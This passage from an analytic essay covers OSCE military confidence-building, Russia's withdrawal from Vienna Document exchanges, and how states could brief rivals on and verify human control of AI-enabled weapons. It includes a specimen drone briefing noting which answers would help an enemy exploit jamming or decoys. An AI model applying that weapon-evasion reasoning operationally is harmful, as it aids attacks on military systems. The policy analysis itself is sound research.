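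Russia could easily send this signal, because no rule obliged it to come. But it did take part in the discussion. According to the OSCE's summary, an unnamed delegate, almost certainly Gavrilov, spoke at length on the second day. He suggested that military experts discuss reducing military activity along the line where the two sides' forces met, moving large exercises back into the interior of their countries, and improving the arrangements for preventing dangerous incidents at sea and in the air. The discussion then turned to nuclear weapons.

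That spring Russia massed troops near Ukraine. In hindsight the first two suggestions are hard to interpret, because Russia would have wanted NATO's exercises further away whether it feared the alliance or was thinking of attacking Ukraine. NATO could not have told which was true from the offer alone, but it might have learned more by accepting and seeing whether Russian exercises moved too.

### What stopped, and in what order

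Russia had been ignoring parts of the Vienna Document for years. Rosa Hernández recounts in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) that in 2014 Ukraine invited unarmed OSCE personnel to look into military activity on its territory, but they could not get into Crimea. In 2021 Ukraine used the same part of the document to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia insisted that it had no obligation to explain and refused to do so, but it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Early in 2022, before the invasion, it announced that it would host no more inspections, citing the pandemic.

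Russia then withheld its annual figures on its forces for 2023. By February 2023, 50 states had sent theirs on time and four had sent them late. Gavrilov said that any figures Russia supplied would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic. A Russian diplomat told TASS that the Czech government had suspended its obligations towards Russia in July 2022. Ukraine had announced that November that it would stop sending data. Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, had already said that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information".

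This fear is reasonable for a state at war, since an enemy could use a list of units and their locations to choose targets. It explains less well why Russia stopped sending its return on defence planning, which includes its doctrine. *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments* (Kravchenko, 2025), a statement by a member of the Russian delegation, responded to a reminder about the missing 2024 return. It repeated the argument about targets, but it also appealed to reciprocity and listed Western states that had sent Russia notices late or had not invited its observers. Russia could have sent a description of its doctrine at little risk, because it would not have revealed where units were. Grievance was therefore probably at least as important as secrecy in Russia's decision not to send one.

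Western governments have also cut contacts. Their policy of "no business as usual" rules out inspections in Russia and Belarus, and since 2022 the Structured Dialogue has shrunk to occasional small consultations without either country.

The Forum still meets, and Russia still attends. The OSCE's *1130th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026), the journal of a March 2026 session, lists one agenda item on Russia's "war of aggression" and another, under which Russia spoke, on its "special military operation". The Russian delegation told the French chair that a chairperson was "a technical moderator, not a political referee", and called the Forum the main European platform for dialogue on military security.

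| Part of the exchange | What became of it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-level Russian attendance at doctrine seminars | Lapsed in February 2021 | Liechtenstein |
| Inspections in Russia | Ended early in 2022 | Rosa Hernández |
| Formal requests to explain unusual military activity | No state had made one between March 2022 and March 2025 | Graef |
| Russian figures on forces | Withheld from the 2023 exchange | Rosa Hernández |
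| Russian return on defence planning | Withheld for 2024 | Kravchenko |
| Meetings of the Forum | Continuing in March 2026 | OSCE |

The visits by generals were the first part of the exchange to lapse, a year before the invasion. The speeches by diplomats have lasted longest because reading statements to one another requires so little of the delegations that they can continue through almost any crisis.

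### The ninth seminar

Near the end of the 2021 seminar, one panel considered what the next seminar would discuss in five years. The panellists were all apprehensive and thought it quite likely that tensions would be worse by then.

The ninth seminar was due in early 2026, given the usual five-year interval. There is no public sign that it took place and no announcement that it was cancelled. The OSCE did hold its Annual Security Review Conference that June, so it could still bring states together to discuss security in general.

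Any state could have blocked the seminar, and both sides had reasons to do so. Most NATO and EU members have declined to discuss confidence-building with Russia while it is fighting in Ukraine, because they think this would normalize its conduct. Russia blocked the agendas of several Forum meetings in 2023 and 2024, and the chairs sometimes held informal events instead. Kravchenko accused Western delegations of anonymously blocking annual events.

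The same problem arose with military technology. In January 2025 Spain, the incoming chair of the Forum, announced a discussion of the responsible military use of emerging technologies. Several states welcomed the plan, but Graef reports that Russia called the Forum the wrong place for it and pointed to the expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. A state that doesn't want to give or receive a briefing on military AI can therefore avoid it by objecting to the venue.

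The seminars could still resume, as the CSCE's Madrid meeting did in 1982. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States said it could not do business as usual in Madrid, and the meeting broke off from March to November 1982. Neutral states drafted a compromise, and the meeting ended by calling the Stockholm conference, whose 1986 rules became the basis of the Vienna Document. But no two CSCE states were at war with each other then, and the neutral group is smaller now that Sweden and Finland have joined NATO.

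### The argument from the invasion

Three decades of taking part in doctrine seminars did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine and starting the largest war in Europe since 1945, and nobody who relied on the seminars would have predicted the invasion. The doctrine Tretiyak set out in 2016 allowed force to protect the interests of Russia's allies as well as its own. Three days before the invasion, Russia recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as states, and it then presented the attack as help for them. The doctrine was loose enough to allow this, so a listener could not have used it to rule out the invasion.

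The American and British governments predicted the attack in public, mainly from troop movements and secret intelligence rather than from the exchange. Russia's absence in February 2021 was weak evidence of a coming invasion, because a resentful government with no such plan might also have stayed away. Its refusal to explain the troops near Ukraine was stronger evidence, because the Vienna Document's 48-hour rule was meant for such cases. But that evidence was mixed too, since Russia admitted the Swiss inspectors. When Russia ended inspections in January 2022, the pandemic was a believable excuse, because it had disrupted them across the OSCE area.

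Defenders of the seminars reply that confidence-building is meant to prevent wars that begin when one state misreads another, and that no briefing can stop a state that has decided to conquer its neighbour. SIPRI's director Alyson Bailes had already acknowledged this limit in her preface to Lachowski's 2004 history, where she wrote that confidence-building measures had been "most impotent" in actual conflicts.

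The reply works for briefings but not for the whole Vienna Document. Lachowski quotes the Norwegian scholar Johan Jørgen Holst, who wrote that the later measures were designed to "reduce the danger of surprise attack", and a surprise attack is deliberate. Preparations for the 2022 attack were visible for months, so it surprised fewer people than it might have, but it still went ahead.

An accurate briefing can also make a rival more hostile. At the 2021 seminar one speaker, evidently Lieutenant General S. Korniychuk of Ukraine, said that a neighbour's aggression had made new doctrine necessary, that Ukraine was adopting NATO methods, and that foreign weapons and equipment were rapidly improving its forces. If Moscow objected to Ukraine's growing ties with the West, the talk described what it objected to, and there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

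### Looking for a misreading that a seminar prevented

The defenders' reply is also weak, because no event could count against the seminars if their defenders treat every war as deliberate and say the seminars may have prevented others. The defenders need at least one case in which a government misread a rival and a briefing corrected the mistake.

In October 2021, four months before the invasion, the Forum held a session on military contacts about doctrine. The *EU Statement on "mil to mil contacts on doctrines"* (2021) said that such dialogues "play a part in easing political tensions and reducing the potential for conflict" and called for more of them, but gave no example. At the seminar earlier that year, a moderator had asked whether the Austrian dialogues of 2017 and 2019 had led to any new initiatives. The speaker proposed giving the Forum more information later in the year.

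No documented case has come to light since 1998 of a government changing its assessment of a rival because of a doctrine seminar. This is weak evidence that none did, because a corrected misreading would be recorded in a classified staff paper, and an officer who came home less worried would have little reason to announce it. But the seminars also had few good opportunities to correct misreadings. Until 2014, most participants were not much afraid of one another. After that they were, but the Russian presenters explained less and then stopped coming.

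A talk on doctrine would hardly address some of the most dangerous misreadings since 2022. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia called it a malfunction, but Graef writes that intercepted communications suggest the pilot fired deliberately after an ambiguous order from the ground. Governments handle such incidents through bilateral channels, if at all.

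Officers could still use a seminar to explain the rules their pilots follow when intercepting foreign aircraft. On the first day of the 2021 seminar, a panellist said that even adversaries needed agreements on incidents at sea. The next day the delegate, almost certainly Gavrilov, proposed better arrangements for preventing incidents over the Baltic and the Black Sea. The OSCE's summary records both remarks but no attempt to connect them.

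## What a briefing on military AI would contain

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argued for confidence-building measures on military AI in the journal *Orbis* in 2020. Horowitz and Paul Scharre followed with a longer set of proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, and Horowitz later oversaw its revision.

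Horowitz and Scharre worried most about wars that nobody intends. A drone patrolling a disputed border will follow its program even if its commander would have wanted it to back off. Each side may also cut testing short for fear that the other will field new AI weapons first, leaving both with weapons that fail. They called this a "race to the bottom" on safety. Their remedies included talks between armed forces, more openness about testing, and an agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near one another. A doctrine briefing could help prevent rushed testing, because a state that believes its rival tests weapons properly has less reason to rush its own.

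### The Vienna Document as a template

The Vienna Document contains nothing about AI. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, looked for provisions that states could extend to AI. Miotto thought states were unlikely to amend the document while the war in Ukraine lasted, and so proposed that OSCE states apply these provisions to AI voluntarily and that states elsewhere copy them.

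| Provision | What it asks of states now | What Miotto would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter II, defence planning | A yearly report on doctrine, force plans, training, procurement and spending | AI budgets and research, weapons that use AI, and doctrine for using them |
| Chapter II, questions and doctrine seminars | Answers to questions about the report, and discussion of doctrine | Discussion of the new AI material at the seminar |
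| Chapter III, hazardous incidents | An explanation to other states, through a point of contact | Quick reassurance when an AI failure looks like a hostile act, and a shared record of such incidents |
| Chapter IV, new weapons | A demonstration of each major new type | Demonstrations of weapons that use AI |

Miotto left out the observation of exercises, which states would probably find too intrusive. The proposal also covers only the kinds of equipment already in the Vienna Document, such as tanks and combat aircraft. It therefore excludes warships and the control of nuclear weapons, where a misreading could do the most damage.

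Miotto thinks doctrine is easier to share than software for two reasons. A state that admits the flaws in its targeting software tells its enemy how to defeat it. Specialists also still disagree about whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it works as intended, so a state might be unable to prove much even if it opened up its software. There is a precedent in cyber security, where OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine and strategy. Miotto cites research that found even unfriendly states are likely to tell one another about their cyber doctrine, but unlikely to let one another watch their cyber exercises.

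Miotto imagines a state that sends a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. The neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well it navigates, so it might not need to see the software. This is plausible for a drone that only watches. If the drone could attack, the neighbour would also want to know whether it needs a person's order to do so, which depends on the software as well as the doctrine.

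### Principles

A briefing would probably start with principles, since states have already published many. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The State Department followed in November 2023 with the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), 58 states had endorsed it a year later; China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

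China set out its own principles in a December 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI. It urged states, and major powers in particular, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to bear final responsibility. These principles are almost entirely compatible with the American declaration.

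The American texts have also changed. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not mention the Political Declaration. It also rescinds a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the accompanying guidance, which had forbidden the use of AI to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. A rival could fairly ask whether Washington still supports the declaration, and whether the nuclear rule still applies and, if so, on what basis. An American officer at a briefing could answer both questions briefly without revealing anything about a weapon.

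The most useful thing a briefing could add about a state's AI principles is an account of what they have changed in practice. The United States has published some evidence on this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had at least begun to follow six tenets that the Pentagon issued in 2021. But officials on four projects said that their requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

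The audit examined only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, an American general who merely recited the six tenets to a foreign audience would leave a better impression than the audit does, without saying anything untrue. China and Russia have not published a comparable audit, so a frank account from either would add more to what is publicly known. No state is likely to share its risk assessments, because they describe where each system fails.

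A listener would also compare the principles with what leaders tell their own side. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that moving too slowly on AI endangered the United States more than "imperfect alignment" did. A foreign general staff would probably believe that statement more readily than any of the published principles, because Hegseth was not trying to reassure anyone abroad.

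### Judgment and control

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on them, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, and that the right level could differ from one weapon, battlefield or function to another. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but does not have to control it by hand. After that decision, the weapon may pick its own targets.

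Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. Even officials describe the rule inconsistently. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A human "in the loop" usually means that the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, while a human "on the loop" means that the weapon selects targets itself and a person watches and can stop it. The directive allows both, as well as weapons that nobody supervises after launch. The official may have used the phrase loosely, but a Chinese officer who heard it at a briefing would get a false idea of American policy.

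A dispute between the Pentagon and a supplier in early 2026 gave foreign readers better evidence of American policy. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. This does not prove that the Pentagon planned to build fully autonomous weapons with Anthropic's models, since it may have objected to any supplier setting limits. But after the dispute, an American officer would find it hard to tell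 a rival that the United States had ruled out such weapons.

China uses the word "control" where the United States prefers "judgment". In a 2021 paper, China asks states to make sure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, which on its face is stricter than the American rule. But in 2022 China gave the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva a very narrow definition of the weapons it considers unacceptable. A weapon meets the definition only if it is lethal, works without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself until its abilities exceed what people expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China gives up very little by opposing it. China accepts other autonomous weapons as long as they remain under human control.

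Russia has argued in Geneva that each state should choose its own forms of human control, while others want a common standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the session that ended in March 2026 pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase includes both the American term, "judgment", and the Chinese term, "control", without settling what either means.

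A useful briefing would explain human control by describing what the operator does. For each class of weapon, a state could tell its rival whether a person picks the target, approves it, or only watches, and whether that person can stop an attack in progress. It would withhold how many seconds the operator has to step in and the confidence level the software must reach before it fires, because an enemy could exploit both.

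### One weapon under two definitions

Specialists in unofficial talks on AI and security convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have compiled parallel glossaries to show Americans and Chinese how the other side understands the same terms. Delegates to the second Vienna seminar in 1991 wanted a comparative list of military terms for much the same reason.

The term "autonomous weapon" badly needs this treatment. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies it to any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which has five conditions, is far narrower.

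Suppose a drone searches a valley for tanks and attacks those it finds, while an operator watches and can call it back. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only tanks. If a Chinese officer told an American that China opposed unacceptable autonomous weapons, and the interpreter left out "unacceptable", the American would think China had renounced the drone. When the drone later appeared at an exercise, the American would think China had broken a promise. Similarly, if an American mentioned that the United States was developing autonomous weapons, a listener using the Chinese definition might hear an admission that it was building machines nobody can stop.

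A glossary can prevent this sort of mistake, but only if both governments use its definitions, and the Brookings and Tsinghua specialists do not speak for either government. Americans also disagree about the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon to update its definitions but keep their basic structure. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A state that briefed its rival only on "weapons" could therefore leave out the software that chooses their targets.

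Briefers are safest describing the drone and the operator's job first and using the term afterwards, if at all.

### How a weapon gets approved

Directive 3000.09 also governs approval, and it tells a foreign reader much more about this than about judgment. The procedure has several steps.

Officials first have to work out whether the directive applies. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions steered by hand. The 2023 text also exempts some of the weapons it covers from review by senior officials. These exemptions normally apply to missiles that attack only the target a person has selected, defences that fire at incoming missiles or drones while an operator supervises, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

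Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it before formal development begins. The first two must approve it again before it enters service, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes the Pentagon's lawyers, testers and AI officials advises them.

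The officials rely on test results. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and it must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or prompt an operator for instructions. Its controls must make sense to a trained operator. If the weapon changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, the testers must examine it again.

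The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A recent law then requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Lawyers review new weapons separately. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. If a weapon selects its own targets, the lawyers can hardly judge whether it can lawfully be used at all without the testers' results, because they need to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Armies rarely publish these reviews.

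It is unclear how much of the American procedure will last. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. The Pentagon could have changed the rules without announcing it, because the law requires it to report changes to Congress but not to the public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so a rival cannot assume that the public documents contain the whole policy.

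A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. A Chinese general could ask an American one almost the same questions. The Chinese side would learn more from the answers than from a reading of the 2023 text, which its general staff has certainly studied.

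A briefing could also supply figures, such as how many weapons have gone through the senior review, how many officials sent back, and how many entered service under a waiver. The Pentagon has been unwilling to give this kind of information even to its own public. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to the review. But Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, so the figures should already exist. The Pentagon could release totals without naming any weapon. It would withhold the test results, the legal opinions and probably the names.

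China and Russia are not known to have published a procedure nearly as detailed as this. Outsiders do not know which Chinese or Russian officials must approve an autonomous weapon, at what stage, or whether anyone can waive the requirement. This makes a fair exchange harder to arrange, because if both sides only described their procedures, a Chinese officer would reveal something new while an American could repeat what is already public. China might reasonably ask for more in return, and the Americans could offer, for example, the figures on reviews and waivers.

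### A specimen briefing

In this invented example, a state briefs a rival on a drone that circles over an area looking for air-defence radars and armoured vehicles, and that can make some attacks on its own. Below are five questions the rival might ask, with two possible answers to each.

| Question | Vague answer | Informative answer | What the informative answer gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the drone attack without a person's approval? | "Only lawful military targets" | "Radars that are transmitting. An operator must approve every attack on a vehicle." | A silent radar is safe, and a fake transmitter will attract drones |
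| Who sets the limits of its mission? | "The responsible commander" | "A brigade commander or above, for at most 400 square kilometres and 90 minutes" | Which headquarters to strike, and how long to stay hidden |
| What does it do if it loses its radio link? | "It behaves safely" | "It goes on attacking radars until its time runs out, but leaves vehicles alone" | Jamming protects vehicles and does not protect radars |
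| Which software changes go back for testing? | "We test everything thoroughly" | "Any change to what it can recognise or attack. That was three of last year's eleven updates." | Roughly how often the drone learns to see through new decoys |
| Did it skip any review? | "It followed every procedure" | "It entered service under a one-year waiver, which ends in June" | The drone is new, and may have faults that nobody has found |

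Only the informative answers are specific enough that events could disprove some of them. If the drone attacked a lorry while its link was jammed, the rival would know that either the answer about lost links was wrong or the drone had malfunctioned, and could ask which.

Some answers would help an enemy more than others. Admitting that the drone hunts radars by itself may help an enemy very little, because such weapons are old and well known. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals without an operator's approval, dates from the 1990s, and its maker advertises the ability. The answer about vehicles is more useful to an enemy, who will bring more jammers after learning that jamming protects its tanks. A state might still answer in part, confirming that the drone keeps attacking radars after it loses its link but saying nothing about vehicles.

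That partial answer is hardly reassuring, but the rival has reason to believe it because the speaker risks a hostile reaction by giving it. Russia believed Bismarck's warning for the same reason. The rival would probably already suspect as much, since the main military argument for such weapons is that they can operate where communications fail.

The value of an answer about reviews depends most on who gives it. Congressional committees would already have been notified of an American waiver, so a listener would learn more if an American officer denied a waiver than if a Chinese or Russian officer did. Any of these officers would find it awkward to admit one, because admitting that the state hurried could push the rival to hurry too and worsen the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre feared. The officer could soften the admission by explaining what the drone may not do until the review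 is complete.

A state could also describe only how it uses the drone in peacetime. It might tell its rival that the drone flies unarmed within 50 kilometres of the border, or cannot attack without an operator's approval. This would help a radar crew or a pilot near the border avoid mistaking a patrol for an attack, but it would reveal little to an enemy planning a campaign, because the rules would change once the fighting began. The weakness of this approach is that switching to wartime rules may take only a few minutes and a software command. The rival would most want to know about the switch in a crisis, when the state has the strongest motive to hide it.

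## How a rival could check what it is told about AI

Western governments could check the Soviet cuts of 1988 by counting the tank divisions that left, and moving those divisions back would have taken months. If a state promises that its drones will wait for a person's approval, its rival has nothing to count, and a software update could end the practice without changing how the drones look.

### Lookalike weapons

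The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a detector to tell the missiles apart by their neutron emissions. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not well enough to settle an argument between experts.

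Software also changes faster than anything inspectors have had to track. A state could let them read a drone's code and replace that code after they left, far faster than it could build another missile. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that states could instead restrict things outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all of them, autonomous or not, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because it was hard to tell which carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban is easy to check, but a rival would learn nothing from it about how a state controls the drones it keeps. Lamberth and Scharre also consider restricting advanced chips. Chip restrictions work best against the training of large models, because running a finished model takes much less computing power. They would therefore reveal little about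 a drone already in service.

### Signs of human control

Human approval of what drones do requires people, communications and time. If a state lacks any of these, its claim that humans give approval is false, regardless of its software. Outward signs that it has all three are weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the drones may still act without waiting for approval.

Budgets are the weakest sign. Governments have long looked for signs of offensive plans in each other's military spending, but *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) explains that this works badly for cyber forces because attackers, defenders and spies buy much the same tools. Similarly, a drone that needs human approval to attack has much the same camera and processor as one that does not. Purchases of control stations and satellite bandwidth are more informative, since a drone that attacks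 without approval has less use for them. A state could buy them to mislead a rival, but that would be expensive.

Pleil thinks that recruitment might reveal more than purchases, especially to someone who also knows which units the recruits join. For drones, a rival could compare the number of operators with the number of attacks. Suppose 600 drones attack within four minutes and the state has 50 operators on duty. If an operator needs two minutes to check a target, they can approve only 100 attacks in that time, so the other 500 had a hasty approval or none. The ratio of operators to drones is weaker evidence on its own, because automatic navigation lets one person look after many drones that rarely attack. A state could also train many operators and give them drones that do not need their approval.

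Foreign observers at an exercise can see what a drone does when its communications link fails. In the earlier Bayesian example, this kind of observation changed the rival's beliefs most. Observers would learn more if they, rather than the host, chose when to jam the link, though the host could still load cautious software just for the exercise. A rival that watches secretly, by satellite or from a ship offshore, avoids some of this staging, but it will seldom know whether the link was working.

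A drone that sends pictures to an operator and waits for an order normally has to transmit, and a rival can listen for the signals. If a drone attacks through jamming heavy enough to block any radio link, probably nobody approved the attack at that moment, though somebody may have picked the target earlier. Radio silence is weaker evidence than it used to be, because Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that a pilot steers throughout the flight by fibre-optic cable, with no need for radio. A state could also easily fake a working link, because an eavesdropper can't tell encrypted orders from encrypted nonsense.

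Published accident investigations can show how much control people had over a weapon in practice. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's operators had decided to fire, but the British inquiry found that such crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Few states would have admitted this in a briefing. However, the state under suspicion often writes the report itself, and it can blame a technician or publish nothing. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests a partial remedy, which is for a state to disclose weaknesses in its AI beforehand so that it will be easier to believe if it later blames an accident on one of them.

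War provides the most realistic evidence, which both the enemy and third countries can study. If drones keep attacking a crude decoy that a person would have recognised, a rival has reason to doubt that anyone is approving the attacks. But tired soldiers fall for decoys too, and a state can always blame an operator for what its software did.

An army that captures a drone can examine its processor and, with luck, its software. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that a Russian drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia computer module and could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine had an interest in saying so, but other experts can check a claim about a named component. A wreck can occasionally confirm a claim of human control, because a drone without the hardware to recognise a target cannot select one. More often it shows what the drone could do but not what its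 commanders allowed it to do. Designers can also make the memory erase itself, and the next batch may run different software.

These signs are harder to fake together than one at a time. A state that wanted to fake human control would have to hire operators, buy bandwidth, and stop its crews from mentioning that their approval made no difference. A large military could do this, but might decide it was not worth the trouble.

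### Demonstrations without the software

Miotto proposes that states demonstrate new AI-enabled weapons to one another, as the Vienna Document already asks for other major weapons, but keep the software private. One of Miotto's examples is an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and changes it along the way. Visitors would watch it drive and hear how it improved on earlier models, but would not see the algorithm or its training data. Miotto expects some states would welcome the chance to show off.

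The argument holds for what a weapon can do. When 50 foreign officers watch a vehicle drive round a fallen tree, they know that it can do so. But a demonstration is much weaker evidence of human control, which requires that a weapon never fire without approval. Suppose visitors watch a drone lose its link three times, and it holds its fire each time. A drone that fired without approval in 63% of such cases would still pass all three tests one time in 20. At the same one-in-20 threshold, 20 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 14%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

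Even 300 runs would help only if the drone being demonstrated had the same software as those in service. Visitors could ask to pick one from a line of 40, which would make it harder for the host to prepare a special model for the demonstration. The host could also give them a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about how the software works, but an inspector who returned a year later could ask for it again and see whether it had changed. The inspector would have to trust the computer that calculated it, since a rigged one could output last year's hash.

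A state that shows its drones holding back when jammed also reveals to an enemy that jamming works. Accepting this risk would normally make the state believable, but a dishonest state could benefit from faking the demonstration. An enemy that then relied on its jammers would discover in war that the drones attacked despite the jamming. A careful general staff will therefore keep its other defences even after watching such a demonstration.

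Shoker and colleagues suggest that rivals test AI models together, much as states now hold joint war games. They propose red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This shows how a model behaves without revealing much about how its makers built it. They focus mainly on large language models and acknowledge that testers see only part of what such a model can do. The rival's testers would also learn some ways to make the model fail.

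Engineers may eventually be able to provide stronger evidence. Lamberth and Scharre mention devices that would alert inspectors to any change in a weapon's software, and rules built into the hardware so that an update could not remove them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips in drones could give outsiders assurances about how the drones make decisions. It calls the idea quite speculative and notes that a state could stop the verification at any moment. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns systems other than weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with general-purpose models, where a verifier can sometimes rerun a computation to see whether it matches what a state declared, but a verifier could not rerun a drone strike.

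### The OSCE cyber measures

Cyber forces pose a similar problem, because outsiders cannot count malicious software and governments do not agree on what a cyber weapon is. The OSCE's 16 voluntary cyber measures, 11 from 2013 and five from 2016, include no verification procedure. They are the nearest precedent for exchanging doctrine about capabilities that outsiders cannot see. Pleil has traced what became of each measure.

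| Measure | What it asks of states | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share views on cyber threats | Some states do so regularly |
| 3 | Consult when an incident could cause tension or conflict | Rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025, but have never used it in a real case |
| 7 | Share strategies, policies and organisation | Had posted more than 200 documents by 2019; use of the platform has since declined somewhat |
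| 8 | Name a contact point | About 60% had done so in 2015, and all but one have now |
| 9 | Share definitions, and later agree on a glossary | Collected over 2,000 terms, but gave up on agreeing common definitions |
| 15 | Work together to protect critical infrastructure | 35 of 57 have, or are developing, a scale for rating the severity of incidents |

Measure 7 comes closest to a doctrine briefing. Each state decides how much to submit, and many publish the same strategies on their own websites, so a rival may learn little new from the exchange. The documents can still be informative. Pleil notes that several states now refer openly to offensive cyber capabilities in their national strategies. A rival cannot tell from these documents, however, whether a state's cyber units follow them.

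The contact points have had more practical use. The OSCE tests them twice a year and, in the simplest test, expects them to confirm their details within 24 hours. Kazakhstan used the network to ask another state for information during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic used it during the pandemic to warn of attacks on hospitals, and Germany has used it since May 2022 to share information on major incidents. None of these exchanges checked what a state had said about its own cyber forces.

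The overall figures look better than this. The OSCE reports that the share of states carrying out at least one measure rose from 61% in 2015 to 98% in 2022, but a state can qualify just by naming a contact. Pleil rates the consultation measure as widely implemented because it has been rehearsed. For some other measures, Pleil counts laws that states passed for their own reasons as implementation.

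Russia's invasion of Ukraine damaged this exchange less than it damaged the doctrine seminars. Denmark told the United Nations in 2022 that Russia's aggression, including its cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence-building, yet the meetings and exercises continued. They probably survived because they require so little of states. An AI version might well require just as little, with states submitting principles they had already published, naming contacts and rehearsing procedures. The contacts would be useful if an armed drone strayed across a border, but a rival would need another way to find out whether the drone could fire without approval.

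### Making a false briefing cost more

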